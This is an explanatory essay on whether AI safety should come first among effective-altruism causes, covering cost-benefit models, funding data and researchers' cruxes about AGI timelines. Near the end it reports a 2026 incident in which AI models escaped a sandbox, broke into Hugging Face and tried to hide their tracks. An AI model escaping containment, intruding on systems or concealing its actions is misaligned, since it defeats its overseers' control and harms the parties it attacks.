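# Is AI safety the most important thing to work on when nobody knows when AGI will arrive?

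## What it means to rank a problem first

Effective altruism is a project and a community devoted to using evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good with limited resources. Its members donate money and choose careers across several causes, chiefly global health, animal welfare and the prevention of catastrophes such as engineered pandemics. Over the past decade, a growing number of them have come to think that AI safety should come first. AI safety is technical and policy work meant to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophe, especially by escaping human control. Others in the community agree that the danger is real but still devote their next dollar or working year to another cause.

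Both camps use the same four terms. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Authors set this threshold differently, so two forecasts that name the same year may be about different things. *Transformative AI* is AI powerful enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the pace of technological progress. A person's *timelines* are the probabilities they assign to different arrival dates for AGI or transformative AI. A single date such as 2035 doesn't show how likely they think 2028 or 2060 is. *Existential risk* is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

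People who compare causes usually use *expected value*, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. By this rule, a project with a one-in-ten chance of removing a whole problem is worth as much as a project certain to remove a tenth of it. The rule matters a lot in arguments about AI, where the stakes are enormous and the chance that any one person changes the outcome is tiny. It matters even more to *longtermists*, who think effects on people in the far future matter greatly, and often most, in deciding what to do now.

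### Good done per extra dollar

Holden Karnofsky developed the community's standard tool for comparing causes around 2013, while working at the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework* entry. The initials stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours explains the quantitative form, with "scale" for importance and "solvability" for tractability, in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Each factor is a ratio:

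- Importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar (or extra person)

Multiplying scale, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra dollar, because the intermediate terms cancel. The split is therefore a form of bookkeeping. Health economists have little need of it, since they can often estimate good per dollar directly from trials. Nobody can run a trial of averting an AI catastrophe, so the split is more useful there, because three rough guesses are easier to make and to dispute than a single one.

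Suppose that completely solving some problem would lower the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points, that 1,000 people work on it now, and that doubling their number would solve 1% of it. The 1,000 newcomers would together lower the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, or one in a million each. With about eight billion people alive, each newcomer would save some 8,000 lives in expectation, and a longtermist would add future generations to that count. The inputs are invented, but they show how work with a tiny chance of preventing extinction can have a higher expected value than a dependable health programme. The result is also very sensitive to those inputs. If doubling the workforce solved 0.001% of the problem instead of 1%, the figure would drop from 8,000 lives to eight.

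A problem can score very well on two factors and still be a poor choice because of the third. Ageing accounts for almost two thirds of the world's ill health, and only a handful of institutes study how to prevent its physical causes, but many scientists think it is very hard to solve. Mass immunisation of children is extremely effective, but governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously, so a new donor may find fewer opportunities to help.

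80,000 Hours turns estimates of this kind into scores, where a two-point difference means a factor of ten. It is reasonably confident that one problem beats another when the gap is at least four points, a factor of a hundred, and regards a gap of three or fewer as closer to a tie. It doubts that some problems are 10,000 times better to work on than others, as its scores literally imply, partly because a very high score may be the result of a mistake.

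A problem's score also depends on how broadly one defines it. "Malaria" scores better than "global health" because malaria is an especially promising part of global health, and an advocate could make AI safety look better or worse in the same way. Some safety research may also be unintentional, as when a company trains its product to follow instructions more reliably. When scoring problems, 80,000 Hours leaves such indirect effort out of the headcount and lowers the tractability score instead, reasoning that other people have probably already tried many of the promising approaches.

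### What the next person adds

People tend to take the best opportunities in a field first, so later money and recruits usually achieve less than earlier ones. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means each doubling of effort achieves about as much as the doubling before it.

Say that every doubling of the number of people working on a risk removes 2% of the original risk. Going from 100 to 200 people removes 2%. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 also removes 2%, but now it takes 10,000 recruits to do what 100 did before, so each added person does a hundredth as much. In symbols, if a doubling removes a share *s*, the next person in a field of *N* people removes about *s* ÷ (0.69 × *N*), and that quantity falls in exact proportion as the field grows. (If each doubling removes 2% of the risk that *remains*, the fall is slightly steeper.)

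This is why marginal value, the good done by the next unit of effort, can differ so much from average value. In the example, growth from 100 people to 20,000 removes about 15% of the risk, and the average recruit contributes roughly five times as much as recruit number 20,001 will. Someone who cites the field's achievements as a reason to join it is relying on average value, not marginal value. For the same reason, AI safety might deserve first place when a hundred people work on it and lose that place at ten thousand, even if everyone still thinks the danger is just as great.

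However, the share that a doubling removes can change. Alexander Berger heads Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in effective altruism, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. In *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he writes that by early 2025 more capable AI models had made experimental safety research more tractable, and the main shortage had shifted from useful lines of research to funding and talent. A field can become more crowded and more productive at once, and whether marginal value rises or falls then depends on which effect is larger. Some problems may not have diminishing returns at all, and the EA Forum entry describes a variant of the framework, by William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder, that allows for constant or increasing returns.

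Global health gives a real case of a funder moving down the curve. Coefficient Giving sets a bar for how much good each dollar it spends there must do. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (July 2026), it announced that it would raise that year's commitment from $175 million to $1 billion, and that it was lowering the bar from about 2,000 to about 1,000 as it scaled up its giving. A bar of 1,000 means that a dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to somebody who earns $50,000 a year, or that a year of healthy life can cost at most $100, compared with $50 under the old bar.

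Berger's letter also explains the principle behind such bars. If the next dollar does more good in one area than in another, the funder should move money to the better area until the difference disappears. If a funder did this perfectly, the next dollar would do equal good in each area it funds, even if half its budget went to a single problem. Ranking a problem "first" can therefore mean that it gets the largest share of the money or that it is the best use of the next dollar, and a problem can be first in only one of these senses.

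### Four questions that people run together

An argument over whether AI safety is "the most important thing" can be about whether the problem is serious, whether society should spend more on it, whether it is the best use of additional altruistic effort, or whether a particular person should work on it.

A problem's seriousness depends only on its scale, so ageing is serious whether or not anyone can do anything about it. Whether society should spend more on a problem depends on costs and benefits, and the standard is fairly low, because a government programme pays for itself if each dollar brings more than a dollar of benefit. Altruists with a limited budget have a much higher standard, because each dollar has to do more good than it would in any other use. A programme that did $100 of good per dollar, in the units Coefficient Giving uses for its funding bar, would easily meet the government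 standard but fall short of Coefficient Giving's bar by a factor of ten.

The answer for the next unit of resources may also differ between money and people. *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving from May 2026, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and that without the hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. If so, one more skilled person is worth far more to the field than one more ordinary donation. However, Coefficient Giving was looking for applicants, which gave it an incentive to think so, and a commenter replied by naming five organisations that they said could each put another $10 million to good use. The response from Coefficient Giving's side was partly that extra money can be useful to an organisation without being useful enough to meet the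 funder's bar.

People differ enormously in how well they would do a given job. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. Differences that large can overturn a ranking of problems for a particular person. A gifted epidemiologist might do more good in pandemic work, and a gifted machine-learning researcher in AI safety, whichever cause is better for most people.

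A doctor might put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at 5% and want governments to spend ten times what they now do on preventing it. She could still consistently donate to vaccines and stay in medicine if she believes that the best AI safety projects already have funders while some vaccination programmes do not, and that her training makes her far more useful in a clinic than in a research lab. Learning that the danger is somewhat worse than she thought would not necessarily change these choices. Raising her estimate from 5% to 10% would double the importance of the problem, but it would redirect her next dollar only if she had thought that vaccines did less than twice as much good per dollar as AI safety.

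A *crux* is a claim such that a person who changed their mind about it would change their decision. Whether a claim is a crux depends on the person as well as the topic. The arrival date of AGI may well be a crux for a donor who thinks that safety research is useful but that AGI is a century off, but it is not one for a donor who thinks such research is useless at any date.

Someone can put AI at the centre of their plans and still deny that the next recruit should go into AI safety. MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, takes roughly this position in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025). He wants the movement to make the transition to a world with AGI a major focus. But he argues that people who work on neglected questions around that transition, such as the welfare of AI systems or the danger of AI-enabled coups, generally do more good than additional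 technical safety researchers. Training fellowships and, in some cases, very high salaries already draw people into technical safety. His argument is about where an additional person would do the most good, and he still supports AI safety work.

### How attention moved towards AI

Open Philanthropy began to fund AI safety in 2015, and 80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016. In 2018, though, only about 5% of Open Philanthropy's grants were aimed at those risks, according to Ben Garfinkel's talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* In April 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. Its statement, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), gives three reasons: AGI by 2030 is "plausible", fairly little work has gone into reducing the risks, and there is a window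 for influence before laws and norms settle. It calls the move a bet that might fail. It also says that not everybody who wants a high-impact career should work on AI, so it treats where the next unit of effort should go as a separate question from what a particular person should do.

Coefficient Giving's spending has grown even faster. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it reports committing $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, about a third of its giving that year. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which adds up public grant lists and uses a broader definition, counts $409 million for 2025.

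The rough estimates below show the split between causes across the whole community in 2025, the latest full year. Lucas Moore of the donor organisation Giving What We Can made them in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*. AI safety falls under catastrophic risks, along with pandemics and nuclear war.

| Share of money moved in 2025 | All organisations (about $2 billion) | Coefficient Giving (about $1 billion) | All except Coefficient Giving |
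|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 50% | 35% | 70% |
| Catastrophic risks | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| Animal welfare | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Climate and other | 10% | 5% | 15% |

Global health was still the largest cause overall. Catastrophic risks received about 20% of the total in 2024, and the increase since then came from a single funder, Coefficient Giving. Among the other funders, the share going to catastrophic risks fell from about 20% to 10%, in a year when GiveWell, which gives only to global health, doubled in size. Moore's totals leave out a few funders that shared no figures, at least two of which support AI safety, so the true share outside Coefficient Giving is probably somewhat higher. The growth in AI funding hasn't come from cutting other causes, as Coefficient Giving is also expanding its health and animal welfare grants in 2026.

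Careers advice has shifted further towards AI than funding has. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours said in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* that it had stopped recommending jobs to experienced people unless the work engages with the changes that transformative AI will bring. It expects them to achieve significantly more in those jobs. It still lists junior jobs in other fields, where people can build skills for later.

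## The case that AI safety comes first

People who put AI safety first can base their case on the number of people who may live in the future, or only on those alive today. Including future people produces far bigger numbers, but a listener has to accept much less to agree with the argument based on people alive today, which economists have recently worked out in some detail.

### The argument from future generations

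The longtermist argument has three premises: the expected number of future people is enormous, their lives will be good on average, and, other things being equal, a future with more good lives is better. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, traces these premises to MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves. If all three hold, an event that ended human history would be a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone alive at the time.

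The invented recruit described earlier saves 8,000 of the people now alive by lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million. If eight trillion people would otherwise live after us, the same recruit saves eight million more. So even if longtermists overestimate the recruit's effectiveness a thousandfold, the recruit still saves about 8,000 lives.

The argument so far supports preventing extinction by any means. It puts AI first only if AI makes up most of the existential risk. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates Shulman and Thornley use, puts the existential risk over the next hundred years at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 0.1% from nuclear war. Ord gives a full-scale nuclear war a 5% chance, but he rates its existential risk much lower because humanity would probably recover eventually. A longtermist therefore ranks nuclear war well below AI. Someone who counts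 only people alive today would rank the two much closer together, since a nuclear war could kill billions even if the survivors rebuilt.

Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism but see two problems with using this argument in politics. The first is that many people reject the idea that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. It is hard to say how many, because people's answers depend on how the question is asked. In one survey they cite, only 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

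The argument also proves too much. If extinction is that bad, a government should accept almost any sacrifice to make it slightly less likely. It should pay researchers to abandon technologies that carry even a tiny risk, build sealed underground colonies, and cut pensions and medical care to fund all this. No democratic government could sustain such a policy. The objection is weaker against a private donor, who is only deciding where to send money she already means to give away, though she still has to accept the argument's premises.

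### Counting only people now alive

Shulman and Thornley's alternative uses the same cost-benefit analysis that American agencies apply to road safety. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Combining Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war gives a 17% chance of such a catastrophe over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade. An American's chance of dying this way in the next ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

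They propose a package of measures against all three dangers that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, and they test it on deliberately unfavourable assumptions:

- Suppose the package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at between about $7 million and $16.5 million. At the bottom of that range, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
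- The benefit may arrive only at the end of the decade. Discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.
- About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

Even that last figure exceeds the cost. The authors think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely. With that reduction, a standard value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

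The argument depends most on the 0.1 points, which they don't derive from anything. They ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit our evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in a thousand. The claim is modest, but it covers the whole package, and most of the money goes to pandemics. AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion, which, on the same unfavourable assumptions, would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000. Anyone who thinks that AI poses a serious risk and that research can reduce it at all will find a reduction that small easy to believe.

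### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks what share of its income a society should give up to make AI safer. He compares AI with Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit that risk, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

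What people would pay to be rid of a risk is only half the answer, because the spending also has to work. In the model, a typical person has an income *y*, spends *x* of it on safety and consumes the rest, *c*. After a period of some years, a single gamble decides whether everybody dies. The probability of death, δ(*x*), falls as spending rises. The person wants to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*

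where *u* is the satisfaction from consuming now, *V* is the value of life after the gamble, and β discounts it for lying in the future. The best choice is to keep spending until the last dollar on safety does as much good as the last dollar of consumption, which means *u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*)β*V*. Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by *u*′(*c*)*c* turns this into

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *v*

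Here *s* is the share of income spent on safety. The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

Jones uses a low estimate for each term. He thinks it plausible that 1% more spending would cut the risk by at least 0.01% of its current level, so he sets η at 0.01. He assumes the risk is 1%. A life worth $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying 0.01 × 1% × 180 shows that society should spend at least about 1.8% of GDP on reducing the risk. This calculation excludes the value of future generations.

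For his main results, he replaces the guess about elasticity with a curve relating spending to risk. The baseline assumes a 1% risk, of which spending can remove at most half. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75%. The gamble comes after ten years. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for those ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

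| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP, each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| The gamble comes after 5 years | 16.9% |
| The gamble comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

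Moving the gamble from five years away to twenty lowers the best annual share by well under half, so the date matters less here than one might expect. The two rows on effectiveness are less intuitive. When money works better than at the baseline, the best share falls from 15.8% to 12.5%, because society finishes most of the job sooner. A high best share therefore doesn't mean that each dollar does a lot of good.

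Nobody knows the true values, so Jones also ran the model 10 million times, drawing each uncertain number at random from a range, such as 0% to 2% for the risk. The best level of safety spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they don't mean there is a one-in-three chance that safety spending is a waste.

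Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar isn't worth it. Jones's approximate condition is

ξ × *T* × WTP < 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, *T* is the number of years until the gamble, and WTP is what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, in years of GDP. At the baseline these are 0.5, 10 and 0.6. Their product is 3, so spending is worthwhile. Make the money five times less effective and the product drops to 0.6, and the best budget is zero. The same happens if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%. In short, one should spend nothing if there is little risk or little to be done about it.

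### Does the arithmetic hold up?

Jones's baseline figures don't seem to fit together. He values removing all the removable risk at 0.6 of a year's GDP, so removing two thirds of it justifies spending at most about 0.4 of a year's GDP. But his baseline spends 15.8% of GDP for ten years to remove that two thirds, which adds up to about 1.6 years' GDP. The likely cause is that the model counts ten years of results from the spending but only one year of lost consumption.

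If one counts the cost of all ten years, *T* drops out of the condition for spending nothing. The product falls from 3 to 0.3, and at the baseline the best budget is zero. The share of runs that end in zero would also be well above a third. This doesn't defeat the general argument, because the outcome is so sensitive to the size of the risk. With a risk of 5%, the lower of the median answers in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the corrected calculation supports spending about 8% of GDP a year. The quick estimate of 1.8% also falls, to about 0.18% a year for ten years. For the United States that is still more than $50 billion a year, over a hundred times the $409 million that Manifund counted for the whole field in 2025.

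The paper has since become a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, and its abstract there repeats the main conclusions. Jones closes his August 2025 slides with a smaller figure, saying it is straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, responded to the paper at a 2025 meeting of the National Bureau of Economic Research. In his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* he calls it "admirably bold" and says economists shouldn't abandon important problems for lack of data. But he doubts several of the inputs. It is less clear what spending on AI risk would buy than it was with Covid, when people knew what they were dying of and what a lockdown cost. He notes that the quick formula suggests spending about $1,000 per person, while the baseline model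 suggests 16% of $86,000, or almost $14,000. The gap comes entirely from different assumptions about how well spending works.

Lashkari also questions whether spending on safety can be separated from slowing AI down, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how companies develop AI. If the two can't be separated, safety spending also delays AI's benefits, and Jones's budget leaves out that loss. Lashkari put all AI investment at around 1% of US GDP at the time. A safety programme at Jones's baseline would have been about sixteen times as large, and it is hard to picture what it would have spent the money on.

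Jones's other points could change the answer in either direction. The wording of the survey behind the risk estimates may have influenced the responses, and some critics think its questions assume the worldview of people who already fear AI. A planner who doesn't trust any single probability might prepare for the worst one. The person in his model also decides only once, while in reality people will learn about the danger as they adopt the technology and can adjust their spending.

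### What people would pay to remove the risk entirely

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how large a risk of extinction humanity should accept for the growth that AI might bring if it outperformed people at every economically valuable task, and how much humanity should pay to avoid that risk. They imagine a benevolent planner choosing between an economy that grows at 1.75% a year under human control and one controlled by AI. Under AI control, the economy grows at, say, 30% a year if the AI turns out to share human goals, but everyone dies at once if it doesn't.

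With the preferences the paper treats as realistic, the planner would take this gamble only if the chance of extinction was below 0.28%. That number depends almost entirely on how much people value getting richer when they are already rich, which is measured by a coefficient of risk aversion. At the paper's preferred value of 1.5, no amount of wealth can raise satisfaction above a fixed ceiling, so there is little to gain from explosive growth and a great deal to lose. At a value of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, and the planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction. At 2, the limit is around 0.001%.

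Growiec and Prettner calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to remove the risk, using the value of 1, which they regard as the conservative choice. The planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Even if the chance of immediate extinction were 1%, with another 1% chance fifty years later, the planner would give up at least 10% a year. Growiec and Prettner compare this with actual spending on safety, which is close to 0% of GDP, and call the underinvestment "colossal".

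This comparison is weaker than it looks. The 87.5% comes out of the consumption of people whose economy grows by 30% a year, and at that rate they would be back where they started in about seven years. Nobody could make that sacrifice out of today's income. The estimate is also for removing the risk completely, and the model doesn't include how far a given amount of research would lower it. A patient might pay everything she owns for a cure, but she couldn't work out from that how much to donate to the laboratory looking for one. This analysis is therefore the weakest of the three as evidence about how much to spend, though it is the best evidence that the stakes are high.

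### From society's budget to the next dollar

Even if all three analyses are correct, they are about a society's total spending and compare safety with ordinary consumption, so a donor can't use them to determine whether AI safety is a better use of money than vaccines.

The elasticity in Jones's formula would help her, provided it is the elasticity at *today's* level of spending. Suppose it is 0.01. Increasing spending by 1% from $409 million would take about $4 million. If the risk of extinction is 1%, that lowers it by one in a million, which again means 8,000 lives. If each of those people has forty healthy years left, a healthy year costs about $13. Coefficient Giving will pay up to $100 for one in global health, so on these assumptions AI safety is much better value, even without counting future generations.

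Jones's full model assumes that it takes a whole year's GDP to bring the risk from 1% to 0.75%. With American GDP at about $30 trillion, an extra $4 million saves about four people in expectation. That works out to around $27,000 per healthy year, hundreds of times what it costs with vaccines. This assumption and the earlier one come from the same paper, but the benefits they imply for the next dollar differ by a factor of about 2,000. Jones didn't need to choose between them because he was asking a different question.

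The longtermist case holds with either figure. If a thousand people will live in the future for each one alive today, even $27,000 falls to about $27. Both versions of the case imply that society spends too little on AI safety, but they differ in how well they support the claim that it comes first. The longtermist version supports that claim across a very wide range of guesses about how well the work goes, while the version that counts only people alive today supports it only if the early work is unusually productive, as it may be in a small field.

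Cost-benefit analysis doesn't single out AI either. Jones says the same framework would apply to asteroids or climate change. Shulman and Thornley point out that their pandemic measures would be worth the money just for preventing outbreaks on the scale of Covid-19. The pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another one by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. That case has an advantage over the case for AI safety because it doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event.

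Their argument also includes a reason to expect the value of extra work to fall quickly. Each measure against a danger leaves less risk for the next one to reduce. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first probability and an early-warning system would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point, but whichever comes second removes only a quarter of a point. Shulman and Thornley use this to argue that a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would achieve nearly as much as a longtermist one, because it would already have funded the best projects. The same reasoning applies to a donor who arrives after other donors. Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year,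 and Coefficient Giving alone committed more than three times that in 2025.

The paper's practical advice is to persuade governments to use a method they already accept. Someone convinced by the paper might reasonably go into policy rather than safety research, and might well spend as much time on pandemics as on AI.

### One researcher's conditions

The economists treat effectiveness as a number to fill in. A person choosing a career has to say what would make the work effective, and Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, did so unusually openly. He was then working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, and was speaking to a student effective altruism group at Stanford. He wanted to replace the loose argument that had convinced him as a teenager with a chain of claims, each of which he could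 doubt separately. He gave the chance that each was true, assuming the ones before it were:

| Claim | Shlegeris's estimate |
|---|---|
| AGI would change the world drastically if it arrived in a world like ours | 95% |
| It could well arrive within 50 years, before anything else as drastic | 60% |
| People can do good by thinking about the problem in advance | 70% |
| AI developers would use good solutions if they had them | 70% |
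| His own research was of the useful kind | 50% |

He counted a change as drastic if it was so large that detailed plans for afterwards make no sense. He thought the first claim depended on the price of running the machine. A machine that matched an average person but cost $500,000 an hour to run would change very little, while one that cost $10 an hour would change almost everything. For the second claim, the other possibilities he took most seriously were biological catastrophes, followed by nuclear or great-power war, stable dictatorships and the copying of human brains into computers. He thought that if one of those came first, people should probably be working on that.

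He criticized the third claim most. Many problems, he argued, get solved without anyone campaigning for them. The crew of a spaceship to Mars, for example, will make sure it carries enough food. He also couldn't think of a clear case in which someone had usefully solved a technical problem twenty years before it came up. But he offered two arguments in the claim's defense. First, researchers can study easier versions of the problem. He wouldn't know how to design a drug safely even with an infinitely fast computer, and aligning a real machine-learning system can only be harder than that. Second, he compared AI safety to computer security, where engineers find it much easier to build a secure system from the start than to secure a finished one.

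The fourth claim also depended on how much more money or time a safe system would take. If it cost only 10% more than an unsafe one, and the reasons for its safety were easy to understand, he thought developers would probably build the safe one. But he feared, and thought it likely, that the safe system would take something like three years longer to build.

Multiplied together, the five estimates come to about 14%, which Shlegeris noted was lower than his actual enthusiasm for his work. This is roughly the chance that every link in his argument holds, not his chance of saving the world. He admitted that the 70% for the third link was more of a weighting than a probability. One commenter put the chance that any particular person's safety work does good at under 1%, but still thought it worth doing because the potential benefit was so large.

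The multiplication also assumes a single route to success. Another commenter cared more about training future researchers, earning the trust of AI developers and showing which systems are dangerous. That person's case didn't depend on the last three claims, because the work could help even if no present-day research solved the technical problem. The product therefore understates the chance of success for someone with several routes.

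Shlegeris said in the comments that he would probably not work on AI safety if he thought the chance of AGI within 50 years was less than 30%. At the time of the talk he put it at about 70%. He set the threshold there because he expected the world to change radically within a century anyway, through other technologies if not through AI, and he wanted to work on whichever change came first. A commenter who expected fewer upheavals from other sources found 30% surprisingly high, and someone with that view could reasonably keep working on AI safety at lower odds.

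By his test, the date is no longer much of an obstacle. The forecasts Growiec and Prettner collect for the arrival of transformative AI range from 2027 to 2047. The third claim is also easier to accept now that researchers can experiment on capable models.

The growth of the field has weakened his case. A commenter asked how low the odds of AGI would have to go before AI safety had enough people to stop recruiting. Someone, evidently Shlegeris, replied in 2020 that he didn't know how large the field should be. But he said it already had far more people than five years earlier, so anyone better suited to some other way of improving the future should consider that more seriously.

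## The case that AI safety matters but does not come first

Most people who have argued carefully against putting AI safety first accept that advanced AI could go very wrong and that somebody should work on preventing it. But they doubt that the next person or dollar should usually go to AI safety, and some reached this view when they set out to test the case for it.

### Kaufman's month of interviews

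Jeff Kaufman, a programmer active in effective altruism, spent most of July 2017 trying to work out how seriously to take the risk from AI smarter than humans. He read, interviewed researchers and posted updates as he went, and in September he gave his conclusions in *Superintelligence Risk Project* (2017). The people who helped him included university computer scientists and leading figures in AI safety, among them Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. He published people's views only with their permission, and one interviewee withdrew after a long exchange of revisions.

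Kaufman ended up undecided about whether AI risk should be a high priority, mainly because the experts disagreed so widely. Highly qualified researchers disagreed about how capable machine-learning systems already were, how capable they would soon be, and how anyone could influence their development. Some thought advanced AI was overwhelmingly likely to go badly, while others thought it was overwhelmingly likely to go well. He thought someone could make progress on these questions, but only if they knew much more about machine learning than he did.

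Kaufman noticed that much of the proposed work made sense as long as disaster was likely enough to be worth preventing, so someone who put the risk at 5% and someone who put it at 50% could support the same project. Whether the work would help mattered more than the exact odds. The best-known approach at the time was MIRI's, which aimed at a full theory of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, because even small design mistakes in a very capable system could be catastrophic. The machine-learning researchers he talked to were mostly negative about this approach because they doubted that theory could advance without real systems to test it on. Kaufman had a higher opinion of research that made existing systems safer, such as letting a system use people's feedback to learn what they want instead of giving it a hand-written goal.

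He thought this research would be directly useful if human-level AI was near, but that the case for it was weaker if human-level AI was far off. Early work might lay foundations for later work, but the same research would be easier to do once the technology had improved, and less likely to focus on a kind of system that nobody ended up building. After talking to researchers, he leaned towards thinking it was more efficient to wait. The remaining reasons for starting early were mostly about people. If safety became urgent, it would help to already have trained researchers and a respectable academic path, and to have kept machine-learning researchers from deciding that safety wasn't their responsibility.

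Kaufman himself guessed that AGI was still "pretty far" away, in both time and technical work. He concluded that some people should work on AI safety, that most of the present value lay in building the field, and that the field should grow slowly and steadily as the people best suited to it joined.

The judgement that safety work would get easier has held up well, as Berger's letter on the state of the field in early 2025 confirms. But he also described a shortage of money and talent, which counts against the advice to grow slowly because training people takes years. To be ready when the work becomes easy, the field has to expand beforehand, and it can do so slowly only if it has plenty of time.

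Kaufman's "pretty far" has held up least well, although he never gave a date. Christiano, whose description of the danger Kaufman quoted in 2017, now sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). Other researchers expect to have longer. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. But even he sees around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion (a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capabilities) will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, which is just over two years away. Daniel Kokotajlo, who is less cautious, puts that chance above 50%.

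Kaufman has changed his mind about both the danger and the time left. In *Why I'm Scared About AI* (5 December 2026), he writes that nobody should be confident AI will go well, that there may be very little time left to influence the future, and that "we must hit the brakes". One of his reasons is an incident that summer in which OpenAI's models escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide their tracks. The damage was slight, but the developers weren't watching closely enough to notice.

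His new view is compatible with part of his old advice. Making AI companies slow down is largely a political task, so a person could share his fear and still think technical safety research should be left to the people best suited to it.

### A change too large to steer

Kaufman's doubts in 2017 were mostly about timing. In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, raised a problem that remains even if AI will be important. He started from an argument that many longtermists found persuasive: effects on the future matter most, technology will make the future very different, and AI will probably bring some of the largest changes, so working on AI is a good way to influence the future. He accepted the premises but denied that the conclusion follows.

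Electricity, the steam engine, the wheel and steel all transformed the world, but it is very hard to think of anything someone could have done early in the development of any of them that would have had a lasting effect and that they could have known would be good. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted the industrial revolution to go well for people in the 21st century probably couldn't have done much about it. He would have needed to find an issue that was still undecided and would stay settled once decided, and to know in advance which outcome would be better.

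This objection applies to the longtermist case in particular. The Englishman could have done a lot for the factory workers of his own time, and someone who counts only people now alive might think that was enough. The comparison also fits extinction less well than other dangers, because nobody in 1780 had reason to fear that steam engines would kill everyone. Extinction would be permanent and plainly bad, so if AI could cause it and people today could make that less likely, they could improve the long-term future.

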